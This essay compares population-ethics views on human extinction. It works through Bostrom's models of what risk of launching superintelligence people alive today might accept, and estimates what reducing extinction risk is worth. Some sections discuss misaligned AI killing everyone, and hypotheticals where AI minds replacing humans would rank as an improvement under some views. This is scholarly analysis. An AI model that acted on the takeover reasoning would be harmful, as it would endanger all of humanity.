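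Longer lives could also matter to people who don't add up losses across individuals. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that if we should minimize the strongest complaint, the strongest complaints will come from people who stand to lose an enormous future. Someone who might have lived for 1,400 years has a larger complaint about being killed than someone who would have lived for 40, even if we don't count the losses of the other 8 billion people. How much larger depends on whether we reduce her complaint because the longer life was only a possibility.

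### Waiting to find out

It isn't obvious that a woman of 30 who might live for a thousand years should do anything about it now. She will probably learn within 70 years whether she will live far longer than usual. Until then she can plan for an ordinary life and change her plans if a treatment arrives. Preparing now for the year 2900 would gain her very little, and it would waste some of her best years if she died at 85.

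Someone who doesn't know whether she could live for centuries can reasonably wait to find out before thinking about savings or a second career. But waiting is bad advice when it would remove the choice. If humanity dies out tomorrow, she will never learn whether she could have lived that long, and she can't go back and prevent the catastrophe.

The case of the hidden device set to go off in 150 years shows how much depends on timing. With ordinary lifespans, the device threatens nobody who counts for a presentist. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that everyone alive today will live another 1,400 years. If they do, the device will take 1,250 years from each of them, so the expected loss is about 1 trillion life-years. Even so, if they could disarm it just as easily in a century, they could wait to see whether any of them were still alive. They couldn't wait if the device were set to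 go off tomorrow, or if disarming it took a century of work.

Someone who dies a year before a treatment for ageing arrives loses her chance of a longer life, just as she would if humanity died out. Bostrom calculated that, on the total view, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. Everyone now alive would die during that delay, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the treatment arrives.

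## Extinction by AI and the risk that existing people could accept

Preventing most catastrophes that threaten humanity doesn't delay a treatment for ageing. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, doesn't slow medical research, so the chance of a very long life only makes deflecting it more valuable.

Advanced AI is different because it might also provide a treatment that stops ageing. A *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might develop one soon enough to help people now alive. But if it were *misaligned*, with goals its makers never intended, it might kill everyone. The prospect of a much longer life is therefore a reason to build the technology as well as to fear it.

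Bostrom asks how much of this risk would be worth taking if only people alive now counted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to play is safe.

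### The break-even risk

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate without it and *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, and let *q₀* and *q₁* be the quality of a year of life in each case. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises quality-adjusted life expectancy as long as

*x* < 1 − (*q₀m₁*) / (*q₁m₀*).

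With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the quality of life does not improve, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

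The first two rows of the table are Bostrom's cases. The other rows apply his rule to cases where medicine might extend life without superintelligence, or where only some people get the treatment.

| Case | Expected years without launch | Expected years after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 1,400 years | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Everyone gets 60 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
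| 10 percent chance of 1,400 years without superintelligence | 176 | 1,400 | 87% |
| 50 percent chance of 1,400 years without superintelligence | 720 | 1,400 | 49% |
| 90 percent chance of 1,400 years without superintelligence | 1,264 | 1,400 | 10% |
| Only one person in 10 gets the treatment | 40 | 176 | 77% |
| Only one person in 100 gets the treatment | 40 | 54 | 25% |

The 97 percent figure therefore depends on superintelligence being the only route to a much longer life. If other research would probably extend lives that much in time for people alive today, they would be risking centuries they could expect to have anyway, and AI would look much more like the asteroid. The last row is also misleading because it averages the gains of a few people over everyone, when for 99 people in 100 a launch would add a risk of death and no extra years.

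Bostrom uses "doom" to mean that every human dies. Since a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, he thinks the highest tolerable probability of *misalignment* could be above 97 percent, and plausibly as high as 100 percent on his assumptions.

### How long to wait

A patient might also postpone the operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall while researchers work on safety. If the initial risk is *p₀* and it shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, the risk after *t* years is *p₀e*^(−*rt*). Someone alive today can then expect

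(1 − *e*^(−*m₀t*)) / *m₀* + *e*^(−*m₀t*) (1 − *p₀e*^(−*rt*)) / *m₁*

more years of life. The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of reaching the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. This total is greatest at

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)],

provided that this number is positive. Otherwise she does best if the launch happens now.

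Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, so *r* is about 0.105. The best delay is about 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. In the model, about a fifth of the people alive today die during the wait. Average life expectancy is still higher, at about 910 years compared with 700 for an immediate launch, because the survivors face a much safer launch.

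The next table applies the formula to other starting points. The last column gives the risk at launch whenever waiting is worthwhile. This risk doesn't depend on the initial risk, which affects only how long the wait is.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the initial risk is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | 19.7 years | 54% |
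| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years | 32% |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

Rapid safety work leads to a short delay because most of it is soon done. Very slow safety work can also lead to a short delay, or none, because people die faster than the launch becomes safer. This is why, as Haggstrom points out in *full speed ahead*, the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a 95 percent risk of doom. In the basic model, that happens only if safety work cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year. Someone who believed progress was that slow might do better to look for another kind of safety work.

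### Impatience, caution and a late pause

The calculations so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year of life now. If people care less about later years just because they are later, the centuries after a successful launch lose much of their value, while dying soon remains almost as bad. A discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the delay in the main example from 9.4 years to 11.3.

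The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person then also dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. The table uses Bostrom's formulas with an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3 percent discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
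| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| The same, with each extra year adding less than the last | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The last row uses the health economics estimate from Bostrom's paper for how quickly the value of additional life declines. This decline makes people more cautious about risking the life they have, but it adds less than two years to the delay.

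The rate of safety progress probably won't stay constant either. Until the dangerous system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with their work. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, after which the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for some months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes it is worth hurrying to build the system so that the more productive safety work can begin sooner.

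The basic formula also shows when such a pause should end. At a risk of 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling by more than about 9 percent of its current level each year. At 5 percent, it has to be falling by about 37 percent a year, and at 1 percent by about 91 percent. A pause that was right to start can therefore stop being worthwhile within months.

Researchers may not know how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom adds tests. He supposes that its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent chance of causing doom fails a test 30 percent of the time. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent, so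 fixing a launch date in advance would be foolish. Even a sensible testing policy would help only if the people in charge were willing to act on a failure.

### How fast people die while they wait

Bostrom motivates the argument with the 170,000 people who die every day. That comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of 8 billion. But his model has about 2.5 percent of people, or roughly 200 million, dying each year while waiting for AI, which is about three times the actual rate.

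He gets the higher figure by assuming that everyone has the same constant death rate. That rate has to be 2.5 percent a year for people to live 40 more years on average. At a constant 0.8 percent, they would live about 129 more years on average. In reality, most deaths come in old age, so people can have 40 years left on average even though few of them die this year.

This matters because few people die in the early years of waiting for safety work. In the simple population used earlier, only 1.25 percent die in the first year. The table shows the effect on the main example.

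| Deaths among people alive now | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent a year, always | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 1.25 percent in the first year, then rising, as everyone dies at 80 | 13.6 years | 11.9% |
| 0.8 percent a year, always | 19.8 years | 6.2% |

Bostrom's death rate therefore shortens the delay considerably. The last row overstates the delay, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. The correct figures probably lie between those in the last two rows, which means launching at least four years later than in his version, at no more than about two-thirds of the risk.

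With realistic ages, the people who make the plan and the people who carry it out may also disagree. After 13.6 years, many of today's old people will have died and 1.36 billion children will have been born. If the people alive then repeated the calculation for themselves, they would wait another 1.7 years, until the risk reached 10 percent. A presentist has to accept that each group is right at the time it chooses. The disagreement here is small, but Bostrom worries about a more serious version, in which the people who control the launch are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

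The death rate could also change before the launch. Weaker AI systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people create biological weapons, which would be a reason to launch sooner. If medicine greatly slowed ageing first, fewer people would die during the wait, which would be a reason to launch later. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years. In the basic formula, if medicine alone gave people 1,400 years of life, there would be no reason to accept any risk that further safety work could remove. He thinks better lives after a launch might still justify some risk.

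Bostrom models the possibility of getting the same long lives without superintelligence, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the earlier table, a 50 percent chance of this lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 49 percent. A serious attempt to extend life by other means might therefore be the most useful thing to do for people alive today, since it could help them directly and make a dangerous launch of superintelligence less tempting.

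### Slowing down for a year or two

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Suppose developers agreed to delay superintelligence by one or two years, and that launching it without the delay would have a 20 percent risk of killing everyone. The table shows how far the risk would have to fall for the delay to raise the life expectancy of people alive now.

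| Length of the slowdown | At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent | At a death rate of 0.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One year | From 20% to below 18.0% | From 20% to below 19.4% |
| Two years | From 20% to below 16.0% | From 20% to below 18.9% |

If the risk fell by 5 percent of its current level each year, it would be 19 percent after one year and about 18 percent after two. On Bostrom's assumption about deaths, neither a one-year nor a two-year slowdown would be worthwhile, but at the actual death rate both would be. So people who care only about the living could reasonably support either, even if they expect it to reduce the risk by only one or two percentage points.

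On the total view, a far smaller reduction in risk would justify delay. At the actual death rate, about 62 million more people would die during a year's delay, before a launch that might have given them 1,400 years of life each. With the benchmark future at stake, cutting the risk by about one chance in ten million would make up for that loss.

The calculation assumes that people use the extra time well. Bostrom thinks a year's delay would usually improve safety more after developers have built the system than before. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might push work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, let computing power build up until progress resumes explosively, or begin as a temporary ban and become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a company in the lead to use that lead to take extra precautions, since the pause would end when competitors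 caught up. But he says the leading companies are only months apart, so a longer pause would need wider agreement.

He says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. His models leave out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and digital minds with moral status, and they treat the launch date as though someone could simply choose it.

### More wealth or more years

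The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, a utilitarian planner decides when to switch off an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs. The danger accumulates while the AI is running, whereas in Bostrom's model people wait for the danger to fall before they switch the AI on.

Jones found that the risk people should accept depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, and that they should accept much more if AI also reduces death rates. Bostrom's go/no-go rule shows why. Suppose that no amount of wealth could make a year of life more than 25 percent better. If AI made people enormously rich but they still had 40 years left, the break-even risk would be 20 percent. If it also halved their death rate, they would have 80 years, and the break-even risk would rise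 to 60 percent. With 1,400 years, it would be about 98 percent.

Bostrom's high tolerance for risk depends on AI greatly extending people's lives, so someone who expects AI mainly to produce wealth should not adopt it. It is also doubtful whether very long lives are worth proportionately more than ordinary ones.

### Who gains, who consents and who comes after

Bostrom suggests that one can also read the probability of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics have used this reading against him. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The survivors would have 336 billion life-years, more than the 320 billion everyone would have had without the launch. The go/no-go rule treats this the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, yet hardly anyone would find it acceptable to kill 7.76 billion people so that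 240 million could live for centuries.

He has replied that the simplest model is about life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He adds that killing randomly chosen people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal results even when everyone had an equal chance. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. But the critics also note that the certain massacre leaves 240 million people who could continue humanity, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about what comes afterwards has a reason to think the gamble is worse in that respect.

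People's interests in the gamble also differ. In the main example, someone whose death rate gives her an average of 10 more years would want a launch within about four months, at a risk of 48 percent. A child of ten who could count on living to 80 and then getting her youth back would do best to wait almost 70 years, when the risk would be well below 0.1 percent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the launch forward. It would also expose the child to a danger she could have avoided by waiting.

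The surgery comparison obscures this conflict because a surgical patient bears the risk, receives the benefit and gives consent. Nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people whether they accept the risk from AI, and some would refuse. Bostrom has replied that one can work out what would serve people's interests without deciding who should make the choice. That is fair, but it means that even a favourable result wouldn't entitle a company to launch on everyone's behalf, just as a surgeon who is right about a patient's life expectancy still needs her permission.

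Another objection is that people want more than years of good life for themselves. Parents want their children to outlive them, for example. Bostrom allows that an old person might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but notes that the grandchildren might accept an earlier one for hers. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. His reply covers concern about living relatives, but not the wish that the world should go on. If Scheffler is right about how much people depend on future generations, living people have that wish, and a person-affecting view should count it.

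Even a modest concern for humanity's survival would make a large difference. If people in the main example were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4 before launching AI, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 percent to about 6.3 percent. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. If other dangers carried a 20 percent risk of extinction each century, she would launch after about 30 years, when the risk from AI had fallen to about 2 percent.

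Haggstrom finds it very uncharacteristic of Bostrom to focus exclusively on people alive today. Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it might be one part of a more complicated view. He also agrees that people care about the world's survival, and says that including this would require the separate analysis of extinction risk that he left for later. So the recommendations from his models apply more narrowly than a quick reading might suggest.

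In the models, death is also the worst possible result of a launch. A superintelligence might instead keep people alive in misery, or help a small group enslave everyone else. Suppose there were a chance *y* that everyone would live for 1,400 years in a state as bad as the good outcome is good. Each percentage point of *y* would lower the break-even risk by two points, one for the good life lost and one for the bad life suffered. Anyone who gives extra weight to misery would subtract more.

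### What the AI leaves behind

Torres's distinction between equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views also helps in judging extinction by misaligned AI. Nearly everyone in all three groups would condemn an AI that killed 8 billion people, but they would look at different details to decide how bad the result was.

An equivalence theorist would ask how people died. If the AI attacked with drones and engineered diseases, both their terror and the years they lost would count. If it killed everyone instantly and without warning, only the lost years would count. Torres also imagines an AI that persuades people, with good arguments, to stop having children. An equivalence theorist would object only if the AI had manipulated people or the childless world made them suffer.

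Torres, who broadly holds an equivalence view, thinks it still gives us very strong reasons to prevent extinction by AI. Eight billion deaths are too many to imagine, and the victims might also know that nobody would survive them. But if only harm to existing people counts, an equivalence theorist who uses these deaths as a reason against AI must also weigh the deaths from disease and old age that a successful launch might have prevented.

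On a further-loss view, the persuasive AI would also be a disaster, because humanity would still be gone. How great a disaster would depend on what the AI did next. It might run factories forever without feeling anything, or fill other planets with conscious minds that made music and did mathematics. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use "human" to include descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. If AI minds counted as our descendants in this sense, humanity would survive even if every member of our species died.

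On the total view, the loss depends on how well those minds would live. If 10^16 of them replaced the future people in the benchmark and had equally good lives, the loss would shrink from 8 × 10^17 life-years to the 320 billion life-years taken from people alive now. If the AI minds' total welfare exceeded that of the people they replaced by more than one part in 2.5 million, the gain would outweigh the remaining loss, and the total view would rank the takeover above human survival.

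On a strict person-affecting view, the AI minds' happiness couldn't make up for a single human death, because those minds would exist only as a result of the takeover. Although this view seemed to take extinction too lightly, it makes replacing humans with happier minds harder to justify than the total view does. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry would add that if the new minds were miserable, their suffering would make the takeover worse.

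Conscious AI could carry on humanity's final value if that value lies in reason. If the value instead depends on a continuing human history, as Frick suggests, it might matter whether the AI had learned from us and cared about what we had made, or had merely used our cities as raw material. It would be odd, though, for an AI that respected humanity to kill everyone.

Pro-extinctionists' judgment of a world without people also depends on what replaces humanity. They would lose their reasons for preferring such a world if an AI destroyed the rest of nature or created vast numbers of suffering minds.

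The person-affecting verdict could also change if conscious AI systems existed before the takeover. They would then count as existing people under this view, although Bostrom's models leave them out. Suppose developers had already made 100 billion conscious copies of an AI system, and each would gain four good years if humans disappeared. Together they would gain 400 billion life-years, more than the 320 billion that humans would lose. Someone who only adds up existing people's gains and losses would have to call human extinction an improvement.

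## What these views would spend to prevent extinction

On a strict person-affecting view, extinction tomorrow would mean the loss of 320 billion life-years, 2.5 million times less than the benchmark. To decide whether preventing it is worth the money, someone who counts only living people would also need to know what prevention costs, what it would save and what else the money could buy, as a health minister would when considering a vaccine.

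### Lewis's price for a year of life

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, started with a population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. That leaves people an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in all. He assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that a project costing $1 billion a year would reduce this risk by a hundredth, so that funding it all century would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

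One year of the project then lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average that saves 247,000 life-years, at about $4,000 each. Lewis also entered ranges instead of single numbers, which gave 330,000 life-years saved at an average cost of $9,200 each. But $1 billion divided by 330,000 is only about $3,000. The higher figure probably comes from averaging the cost over many simulated cases, where a few in which the money achieves very little raise the average. The $3,000 figure is the better guide for someone with a fixed sum to spend, because it reflects how many life-years that sum saves on average.

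His estimate of 32.5 remaining years is also too low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. Someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. With 320 billion life-years at stake, the project costs about $3,100 per life-year.

Lewis thought preventing extinction was unlikely to be the best use of money on a person-affecting view, and that we should be suspicious of a calculation that made it the best. But he thought it compared well with what rich countries pay for extra medical care. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that Britain's health service adviser recommends a limit of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life. By contrast, Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. If that life is a child's, with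 70 years ahead, each year costs about $71, compared with 44 times as much for Lewis's project.

The comparison depends heavily on his figure of 1 percent for the risk of extinction per century. If the risk were 20 percent and the project still cut it by a hundredth, saving a life-year would cost about $160, little more than twice what it costs with bed nets.

It also depends on when the spending reduces the risk, because each further year of the project is worth less to a presentist as people now alive die. In the simple population used earlier, people alive today would have 245 billion life-years left to lose in ten years' time, and an average of 85 billion over the century. Lewis acknowledges this problem and avoids it by pricing a single year. The table shows how the results change when later years are included, with the risk back at 1 percent.

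| What the money buys | Cost per life-year for a presentist | Cost if everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe counts |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the project, now | $3,100 | $3,100 |
| The project every year for a century, at $1 billion a year | $11,700 | $3,100 |
| The same cut in risk for the whole century, for a single $1 billion | $117 | $31 |

A wide necessitarian would use the last column, but a narrow one would use figures closer to the presentist's, since a project this large would change who is born. The bottom row might represent a treaty that costs a lot to negotiate and then stays in effect. Such a treaty would be more cost-effective than bed nets if later victims count, and somewhat less so if they don't.

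### What governments already pay to save lives

Governments rarely compare their spending with the cost of saving lives with bed nets. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

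Shulman and Thornley apply this to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not anyone survives. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, which they combine into a total risk of 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

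They then propose measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect all this to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep discount for benefits that arrive in ten years, the lives are worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the measures would be worth more than they cost even if nobody else counts.

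The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that these measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a judgment, and a small error would matter, because with a cut below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would no longer cover the $400 billion cost. Their other assumptions are deliberately cautious, though. With a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, and the department's main figures, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Oddly, about $300 billion of the itemized costs are for pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI, even though Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is more than three times as large.

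Jones (2025) considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's income per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this is 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year, before accounting for how effective the spending is. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

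To account for how well spending works, he assumes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction in about ten years, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, he finds that the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, reports his conclusion as spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

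All of these figures exclude future generations. If Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, the 15.8 percent rises to 29.5 percent, and the simulation average rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent.

But Jones's shares of GDP look too high by his own valuation of a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, and in his model it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. His formula seems to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the consumption people give up in only one of those years. If we count all ten, the best amount to spend is zero at a risk of 1 percent. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, and the best amount reaches 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. In a survey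 of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. So his large shares may be right, but only if we use the researchers' estimate of the risk instead of his own cautious one.

The three calculations also disagree about how much safety money can buy.

| Calculation | Risk | Assumed effect of spending | Implied cost of removing one percentage point |
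|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Extinction, 1% this century | $1 billion removes one chance in a million | $10 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley | At least 5 billion deaths, 17% this century | $400 billion removes 0.1 points | $4 trillion |
| Jones | Extinction by AI, 1% in about ten years | A year of American GDP removes 0.25 points | $124 trillion |

If each life is valued at $10 million, 330 million Americans would pay $33 trillion to remove one percentage point of risk. That is well above the first two costs and well below the third. Nobody has measured the effect of such spending, so a person-affecting case for large budgets depends mainly on a guess about that effect.

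The government's test is also much easier to meet than the standard of being the best way to help living people. Even if we count everyone in the world, Shulman and Thornley's measures cost about $2,250 per life-year, over 30 times as much as bed nets. An American agency can ignore that difference because its job is to protect Americans, but a person-affecting view gives living people the same weight wherever they live.

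### Where the total view asks for more

Shulman and Thornley think the argument from unborn people "overshoots" as a guide for democratic governments. It would justify extreme sacrifices by living people, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, for minuscule reductions in risk. If we multiply the value of survival in Jones's formula by 2.5 million, to match the benchmark, the best amount to spend is more than 95 percent of GDP.

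They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as one based on the total view, and that voters could accept it. If so, the enormous gap between the views only modestly affects what governments should do first, because both views justify funding the cheap measures that governments currently neglect.

The views diverge more over refuges. Suppose a shelter would bring 1,000 people through a catastrophe that killed everyone else. Even if the catastrophe were certain, the shelter would save only about 40,000 life-years for people now alive. Bed nets could save as many for less than $3 million. On the total view, saving those survivors might be worth nearly the whole benchmark. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people who care about the far future should persuade others to care too, so that governments can fund refuges that citizens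 are willing to pay for.

### Whether extinction is special even if extra lives count

Alexandrie and Eden accept that additional good lives make the world better, but they dispute that anyone who holds the total view must put preventing extinction far ahead of saving individual lives. The usual argument for that priority assumes, as Parfit's comparison does, that the population recovers from any smaller disaster. Whether it recovers depends on how many children the survivors have.

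If social norms decide family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been, for as long as the norms last. In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic model of fertility, the loss can grow over time. Wages rise because workers are scarce, so people can afford more children but also lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the second effect is larger after disasters that kill more than about 13 percent of people.

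Only the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, predicts a full recovery. The survivors have more land each, so they have more children until the land is full again. But in that model, permanently losing farmland also permanently reduces the population, so preventing that loss still competes with preventing extinction.

One way to compare causes is to divide the share of all present and future lives that a disaster would remove by the share of present lives it would remove. For extinction the ratio is 1, since it removes everyone. In the Barro-Becker model, the ratio is also 1 for a war that kills half the population and destroys half the factories and farms. Each survivor has as much capital as before and chooses to have as many children, so future generations are also half as large. If governments already spend so that the last dollar in each area benefits living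 people equally, preventing such a war is as good a use of extra money as preventing extinction. That assumption about government spending is hard to reconcile with Shulman and Thornley's claim that governments badly neglect the largest catastrophes.

Their own example is to spend $45,000 saving a life with a bed net and giving the person's community $40,000 of capital, so that the larger population is no poorer per head. If the extra person permanently raises the population by one part in 8 billion, the benchmark future gains 1.25 million lives. The same money spent on Lewis's project would add about 450,000. So someone who holds the total view might choose the net and the capital, and someone who counts only the living probably would too.

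This doesn't change how much the two views differ on how bad extinction is, but it brings them closer on what to do about it. If every death permanently shrinks humanity in proportion, extinction is about 8 billion times as bad as a single death on both views. Parfit's comparison also changes, because a war that killed 99 percent of people would remove 99 percent of the future. On the total view, as on a simple count of deaths, the difference between peace and that war would then be 99 times as great as the difference between that war and extinction.

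But one family's effect on the population would have to persist for 100 million years, through every change in technology and custom. Alexandrie and Eden don't treat their estimate as reliable, and they accept that natural limits might one day constrain the population again. They claim only that other causes may be as important as preventing extinction, which is enough to undermine the assumption that none are. The causes also overlap in practice, since a laboratory that can detect a new virus early helps against both mild epidemics and extinction.

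### Spending without knowing which view is true

Thornley has argued that every person-affecting view is false, using two cases. In the first, we can create either Amy with a welfare of 1 or Bobby with a welfare of 100, and a narrow view permits either choice. In the second, we can also create both with a welfare of 10 each. If we may still create Amy alone, we may leave her at 1 when she could have had 10 and nobody would have been worse off. If we may create both, we may choose two mediocre lives over one wonderful one. If we must create Bobby alone, adding an option we ought to reject has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible in the first case.

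A wide view avoids the first difficulty by requiring us to choose Bobby over Amy from the start. But suppose we decide about Amy now and about Bobby in thirty years. If we create Amy, the wide view seems to require us to create Bobby later, although we would have been free not to create him if we had never created Amy. Whether a couple must have a child would then depend on whether they could have had a happier child instead of the one they had decades ago.

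These results are awkward, though some defenders have already accepted similar ones. Under Thomas's rules, for example, adding an option can change whether we may choose another. Thornley concludes that, in practice, individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century, because many of the remaining views count happy future people as an additional reason to do so. How much more depends on the strength of that reason, which the two cases don't establish.

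Most people who find such arguments partly convincing will remain unsure. Lewis points out that, given this uncertainty, preventing extinction looks better if it is good but not the best option on person-affecting views than if it is worthless on them. One common proposal goes further and weights what is at stake on each view by how likely we think the view is to be true.

Suppose someone has $1 million to spend. Bed nets would save about 14,000 life-years. Lewis's project would save 320 life-years for people now alive, but 800 million on the total view with the benchmark future. Assuming that bed nets have no lasting effect on the population, she should choose the project if she thinks the total view has at least one chance in 58,000 of being true, even if she is almost certain that merely possible people don't count.

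The obvious objection to this approach is that the total view would determine nearly every choice merely because it involves the biggest numbers. The approach also assumes that a life-year has the same value on both views, and it isn't clear what would make that true. The total view may not even be the one with the highest stakes. On a view that gives misery absolute priority, the 100 billion miserable lives in Holtug's version of the future outweigh any amount of happiness, so following the view with the highest stakes might mean that she shouldn't fund the project.

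She could instead imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, an idea Lewis mentions. If she gave the total view a tenth of the seats and let each party spend its share, $100,000 might go to preventing extinction and most of the rest to bed nets. The parties could also bargain. The person-affecting party might support a cheap treaty that it likes almost as much as bed nets, in return for votes on something else. Her budget would then depend on how plausible she finds each view and what each party can offer the others, and it would hardly change if the future held 10^20 people instead of 10^16.
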